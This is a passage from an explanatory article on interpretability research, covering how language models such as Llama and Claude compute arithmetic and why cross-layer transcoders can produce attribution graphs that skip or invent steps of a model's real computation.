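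For that step, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama, about 0.2% of the layer, which fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with its own period. Removing all 28 lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons instead lowered it to 86%. Removing just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, much as Haiku's answer blurred without its lookup feature.

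However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size to change the answer by moving the positions on them. Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in the work, calls the account incomplete for this reason in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

These accounts overlap considerably. A neuron with period 10 implements a rule about last digits, and Ameisen and colleagues see their precise and rough paths as versions of the calculations on small and large circles. The accounts differ on whether circles explain the whole mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues consider them only part of it, and some of Haiku's features, such as those for totals that start with 9, don't repeat at regular intervals.

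The choice of method may also explain some of the difference. A sparse dictionary favours units that are rarely active, so it could split one smooth rotation into separate features for each pair of digits. Removing the lookup for 6 plus 9 and checking other sums could distinguish the two accounts. The damage should mostly be limited to sums with those endings if Haiku stores digit pairs separately, but should extend to other sums if it uses one rotation for all pairs and that rotation is damaged.

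### Using one result in the next operation

A longer calculation is harder because the model has to use an intermediate result without giving it as the answer. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as an output. Together with features for the type of expression, they also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication.

Llama does something similar with months. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying activity from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model often answered February. Copying activity from a month question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high as correct.

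The intervention also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. When Llama answered a month question incorrectly, the copied activity often still contained the correct sum, so in those cases the second step had failed.

The clearest longer chain comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to follow the two intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer at the last token. All three rose in the J-lens rankings together at first, then separated. The number 21 reached the top around layer 71, on a scale where 100 is the end of the model. The number 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

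As the work on longer chains of facts showed, the order in which results become readable need not be the order in which a model computes them. The researchers therefore changed each value separately:

1. Average the model's activity over prompts in which an intermediate result has some other value, such as 30 in place of 21.
2. Subtract the average over prompts in which it has its true value.
3. Add the difference to the residual stream at one layer, and check whether the answer moves to the one that the new value implies. For 30, this is 30 × 2 + 7 = 67.

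Changing 21 switched the answer around layer 71 but had no effect much earlier or later. Changing 42 worked around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. This is strong evidence that the model computes the values in that order. If the vector for a new first result had also contained the new final answer, using it near the end of the model should have worked too.

For the same problem, a graph built from J-lens vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains nodes for 21, 42 and 49 in order, but no separate node for the number 2. Instead, a "doubled" node feeds into the node for 42, so the model seems to merge "times" and "2" into a single operation. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

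The researchers also substituted 63 at two points in the chain. Replacing 42 with 63 gave 70, because the model still had to add 7. Replacing 21 with 63 gave 133, because the model still had to double 63 and then add 7.

Most of the influence in this graph passes through parts of the activity that the J-lens vectors don't capture, and the first addition is almost entirely missing. The node for 21 has no input from 4, and swapping the J-lens vectors for 4 or 17 hardly affects the answer. The J-lens can therefore show the order of the three results but not how the model computes the first one.

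## When the graph shows different steps from the model's

A transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly without using the layer's own steps, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps. Such a transcoder is not mechanistically faithful. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training text could have learned a function that differs from the model's on unusual inputs.

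Unfaithful transcoders are a serious problem for claims about multi-step computation, because a transcoder could produce "Austin" without the intermediate step of Texas even if the model uses that step.

### A memorised input in a very simple layer

The simplest demonstration comes from Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The layer in this example takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

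*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly. In one experiment it made up 5% of the training data. The layer does nothing special with *p*, but the transcoder learned a feature for it:

contribution = *p* × ReLU(λ(*p* · *x*) − *b*)

The sparsity penalty favours the memorisation feature because that one feature handles *p* alone, whereas handling *p* in the layer's own way takes three active features. The reduction in the penalty grows with the penalty's strength and with how often *p* appears, and Olah found that the product of these two controls whether such a feature forms.

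With invented values of λ = 1 and *b* = 2, the feature behaves like this on the first three numbers:

| Input | Layer's output | Memorisation feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0), leaving the work to other features |

The transcoder and the layer give exactly the same outputs on *p*. A small change to the first number changes all three outputs in the transcoder, but not in the layer. A graph of this transcoder would show each output depending on all three inputs, which is false of the layer.

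The Jacobian, the table of each input's effect on each output, shows this difference. For the first three numbers at *p*, the layer's Jacobian has a 1 for each number's effect on its own output and 0 everywhere else. The memorisation feature's Jacobian has a 1 in all nine places. Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two tables, here 6, to the training loss. Computing whole Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so Olah compares their effects on random vectors, which gives the same penalty on average. Training with this penalty removed the memorisation feature, but the features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

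Matching a real model's Jacobian perfectly may be undesirable because of superposition. Suppose a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for the feature and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce the nine weak responses too. A transcoder could also improve its match artificially by learning features with very large weights that are barely active, since these change the Jacobian a lot and add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah describes these ideas as preliminary.

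In real models, the match is currently far from perfect. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that are near copies of neurons reached about 0.3 on their own, and the rest reached only about 0.05. Superposition could explain some of the shortfall. The comparison also covers only very small changes to the input, so it doesn't measure how closely the two would match under a large intervention.

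### A transcoder that skips a step

Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder's steps can differ only so much from the model's, because it has to match the model after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also has to match every layer's output, but it doesn't have to compute that output from the previous layer.

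*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, shows how this can go wrong. The researchers built a two-layer model by hand to compute (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. Layer 0 has four neurons:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

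*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

Layer 1 has one neuron, which combines their outputs:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

When *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = −1 and *d* = 1, layer 0 gives *e* = 1, *f* = 0, *g* = 0 and *h* = 1, so layer 1 gives *i* = 1 and the expression is true. If we change *c* to 1, *h* drops to 0, the sum is only 1, and *i* is 0. The model can't produce *i* without first computing *e* to *h*.

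The researchers trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. The PLT at layer 1 read only *e* to *h*, as the real neuron does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT instead learned a lookup table, using eight features at layer 0 and none at layer 1. Four of these features each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and the other four detected cases where one of the XORs is false.

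A simplified version of the feature for our input would be:

ReLU(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d* − 3)

This equals 1 for our input and 0 for the other 15. Because a CLT feature can write to later layers, this one can write *e* = 1 and *h* = 1 into the output of layer 0 and *i* = 1 into the output of layer 1. An attribution graph would then show the inputs leading straight to *i*, with *e* and *h* as side effects that nothing uses.

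Intervening on the original model shows that this is wrong. If we erase *e* through *h* after layer 0, layer 1 computes ReLU(0 − 1) and *i* falls to 0, whereas the CLT predicts that *i* stays at 1.

### Why an extra decoder costs so little

The CLT's sparsity loss, described earlier, depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √4 = 2, not 4. The function tanh then flattens the penalty further. With the activation and the constant *c* both set to 1:

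| What the CLT uses | Joint decoder length | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One feature that writes to one layer | 1 | 0.76 |
| One feature that writes to four layers | 2 | 0.96 |
| Four features that write to one layer each | 1 each | 3.05 |

Writing to three more layers adds 0.20 to the penalty, while adding three more features adds about 2.3. The CLT needs some active features at layer 0 anyway to predict that layer's output, so the solution with the lowest penalty is often to use those same features to predict the later layers' outputs too. Some CLTs fix the number of active features and don't penalise decoder length, so the extra decoders add no penalty.

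A shallow network usually needs many more features than a deep one to do the same job, which should push the CLT towards the model's real steps. A lookup table is easy to build for 16 possible inputs but may be infeasible for most of language. The Haiku graphs do contain intermediate steps, such as Texas in the Dallas question and the lookup for 6 plus 9 in addition, so CLTs don't collapse every step. But the direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" may come partly from the CLT, because an early Dallas feature can write output that the model computes only in later layers.

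The most direct remedy is to add up the decoder lengths layer by layer, so that writing to four layers counts as 4. A commenter on an earlier online version of the work reported trying this on Qwen 3 and seeing little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. The tanh may explain this, since it levels off before a length of 4, where the penalty is still only about 1. The researchers also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would prevent long skips and reduce the compute needed for training, but a CLT could still skip a step within those five layers.

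### Signs of the same problem in language models

Nobody knows the true steps in a language model, so the evidence there is less direct. The researchers trained a CLT on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. Layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Comparably trained PLTs had about the same number of active features at every layer, so GPT-2's own activity probably doesn't cause the imbalance.

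They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B over several dozen prompts, including memorised texts and ordinary sentences. They measured how much of the positive contribution to the top answer came from features in each layer. With PLTs, the total grew steadily from layer to layer. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

We would expect some early concentration even from a faithful CLT. If a model repeats the same feature at ten layers, a CLT should represent it once, at the earliest layer, and let it write to the rest. We can therefore infer from early concentration that the CLT has merged something, but not whether it merged copies of one feature or a sequence of different steps. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different developers, so they may differ in other ways.

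Shabalin and Piotrowski report a related result for two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they measured the share of its squared decoder length that goes to later layers. The less a feature resembled a single neuron, the larger this share was, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. In PLTs, the neuron-like features were also the ones that matched the MLP's Jacobian, so Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a feature that a model really does build across several layers wouldn't resemble any one neuron either.

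### Two explanations of a software licence

The clearest disagreement between the graph and the model on a real prompt involves the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell".

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "sale", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Features for "and/or" and for software licences feed the first group, as do some direct connections from words in the licence, which may reflect memorisation. On this account, the model mostly uses general knowledge of language, with a small memorised correction.

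The CLT graph also has a feature for "sell" and another that is active on the commas in this list. But these connect mainly to features at layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or are almost always active. This looks like pure memorisation, and the researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group.

The researchers checked that group of features on other text. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 controls. Setting them to −0.7 times their usual activation changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". In a licence they made up, the same change made words such as "publishing" and "printing" more likely.

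This is fairly good evidence that Gemma has a general mechanism for verb forms and that the CLT missed it. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally completes the real licence, because it relies on negative activations, which the features never have on their own. The researchers accept that the model might use a shallow lookup here, in which case the intermediate structure the PLTs show would not exist in the model. Georg Lange, who led the work, also says that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences for reasons the team can't yet explain, so this prompt may be unusually hard for CLTs.

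### Does a wrong mechanism matter if the answers are right?

Some commenters questioned what the hand-built model proves. One argued that a single MLP layer could do the whole task, so a CLT with one active layer might be fine. Lange replied that such a CLT can't be faithful, because the real circuit has two steps, and the purpose of a CLT is to show how the model solved the task.

The researchers were also asked to show that the CLT gives wrong outputs on inputs other than 1 and −1. The simplified lookup features illustrate the problem. For *a* = 2, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, the hand-built model gives *e* = 2 and therefore *i* = 1, even though *c* XOR *d* is false, but all four lookup features give 0. The lookup table doesn't match the model on this input, although it is correct on every input used in training.

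The commenter cared about unfaithfulness only when it leads to such wrong predictions. For Lange, correct predictions are not enough for faithfulness. One model could multiply by repeated addition and another by long multiplication, and the two would agree on every input. These positions are closer than they seem, because the two models would probably respond differently if a researcher changed an intermediate result. Anyone who wants to intervene on a model, and not just predict its outputs, therefore has a practical reason to care which method it uses.

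One commenter also thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. Lange answered that the loss encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers. One example isn't enough to establish how often this happens, and the team said it was working on more examples.

### What merging gains

CLTs became popular because their graphs are much easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues report that paths from the prompt tokens to the output have an average length, weighted by influence, of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

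Much of the reduction comes from merging repeated features, such as the seven Copenhagen features in the "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" example, which the CLT represents at layer 1. Merging also makes a graph more robust, because a researcher following the PLT path can't trace it back any further if the dictionary lacks a Copenhagen feature at just one of the seven layers.

In the PLT graph for the same prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the model itself works this way, which Ameisen and colleagues don't establish, the CLT has removed a real interaction along with the repetition.

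The work on the hand-built model suggests telling the two cases apart by direction. Under this proposal, a layer that writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to what the next layer writes has computed something different and isn't just strengthening the same feature. But the work on crosscoders found that the direction for a single concept often drifts between layers, so a new direction alone is weak evidence of a new step.

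### A test on a circuit that researchers already knew

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a CLT to a computation that researchers had already partly worked out. GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it.

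Goodfire's CLT had about 590,000 features. The company picked out those that most affected the answer to the 1711 prompt, then measured which end years each one promoted for about 100 starting years. Several promoted larger numbers, and on ordinary text they were active just before a larger number in a sequence. Goodfire found them with the CLT, without the careful experiments that the earlier work needed.

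The details matched less well. One of the most influential features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. These look more like entries in a lookup table than the known neurons do. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

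Goodfire selected all the narrow features using a single prompt, which favours features specific to 11, so their narrowness may not be the same failure as in the XOR model. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The measurements also treat each feature in isolation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski had clearer success using PLTs to recover the 28 neurons that carry out much of Llama's addition. Three published transcoders contained close copies of these neurons, and removing the copies' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features wrote to the same directions but had little effect.

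### When several circuits fit equally well

Several different accounts of a model's steps may all pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for all such accounts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that each gave the right output alone. On average, a circuit's neurons could be assigned logic gates in 535.8 ways that were consistent with their activity.

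They also worked in the other direction, choosing an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate values under interventions. They tried two algorithms for XOR on this network, and both passed the intervention tests perfectly. So interventions narrow down the possible explanations but may still leave more than one.

Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. The second result gives some hope for language models, although these networks are tiny and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model.

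Different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one task, continuing a sequence of tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with rare tokens generally worked on common tokens, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate rules.

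*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. It seems, then, that researchers have to test case by case whether two circuits amount to the same explanation.

When a model answers two-hop questions, one mechanism can easily look like several. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied three small models on such questions, including one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba, the bridge entity, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only for the bridge entity. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the bridge entity to the right answer. Changing randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

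Yavuz next tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to switch the answer. A single mechanism could produce this result. If each of the 12 neurons moved the score by 1 and the answer changed at 4, any four neurons would be enough, and the group could be split into three sets that each switch the answer. The measured effects added up in roughly this way.

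### Checks for missing or invented steps

A simple first check is to build the graph with more than one dictionary. Any step that appears in a PLT graph but not in the CLT graph is a good candidate for testing. Another check is to count the active features at each layer, since a layer with very active neurons but almost no active CLT features suggests that earlier features are reconstructing its output. Retraining with a different random start can expose features that depend on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a million-feature transcoder this way, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the second run. Agreement between dictionaries is only moderate evidence, because the same sparsity pressure could lead both to memorise the same common phrase.

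Unusual inputs can distinguish a general rule from a lookup table, as *a* = 2 did in the XOR example. For a language model, such an input could mention a licence nobody has published or a fictional place with a stated capital. The comparison has to use the transcoder's own predictions, because the local replacement model matches the original on any prompt by construction. A large rise in the share of error nodes on the new inputs would be a warning.

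The strongest check is to change the suspected intermediate result in the original model, between the layer that writes it and the layer that should read it. If the later result changes to match, a graph without that step is incomplete. The size of the effect alone can mislead. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, so they apparently held no information about the particular question. A swap such as California for Texas is a better test because it must produce a specific new answer to succeed.
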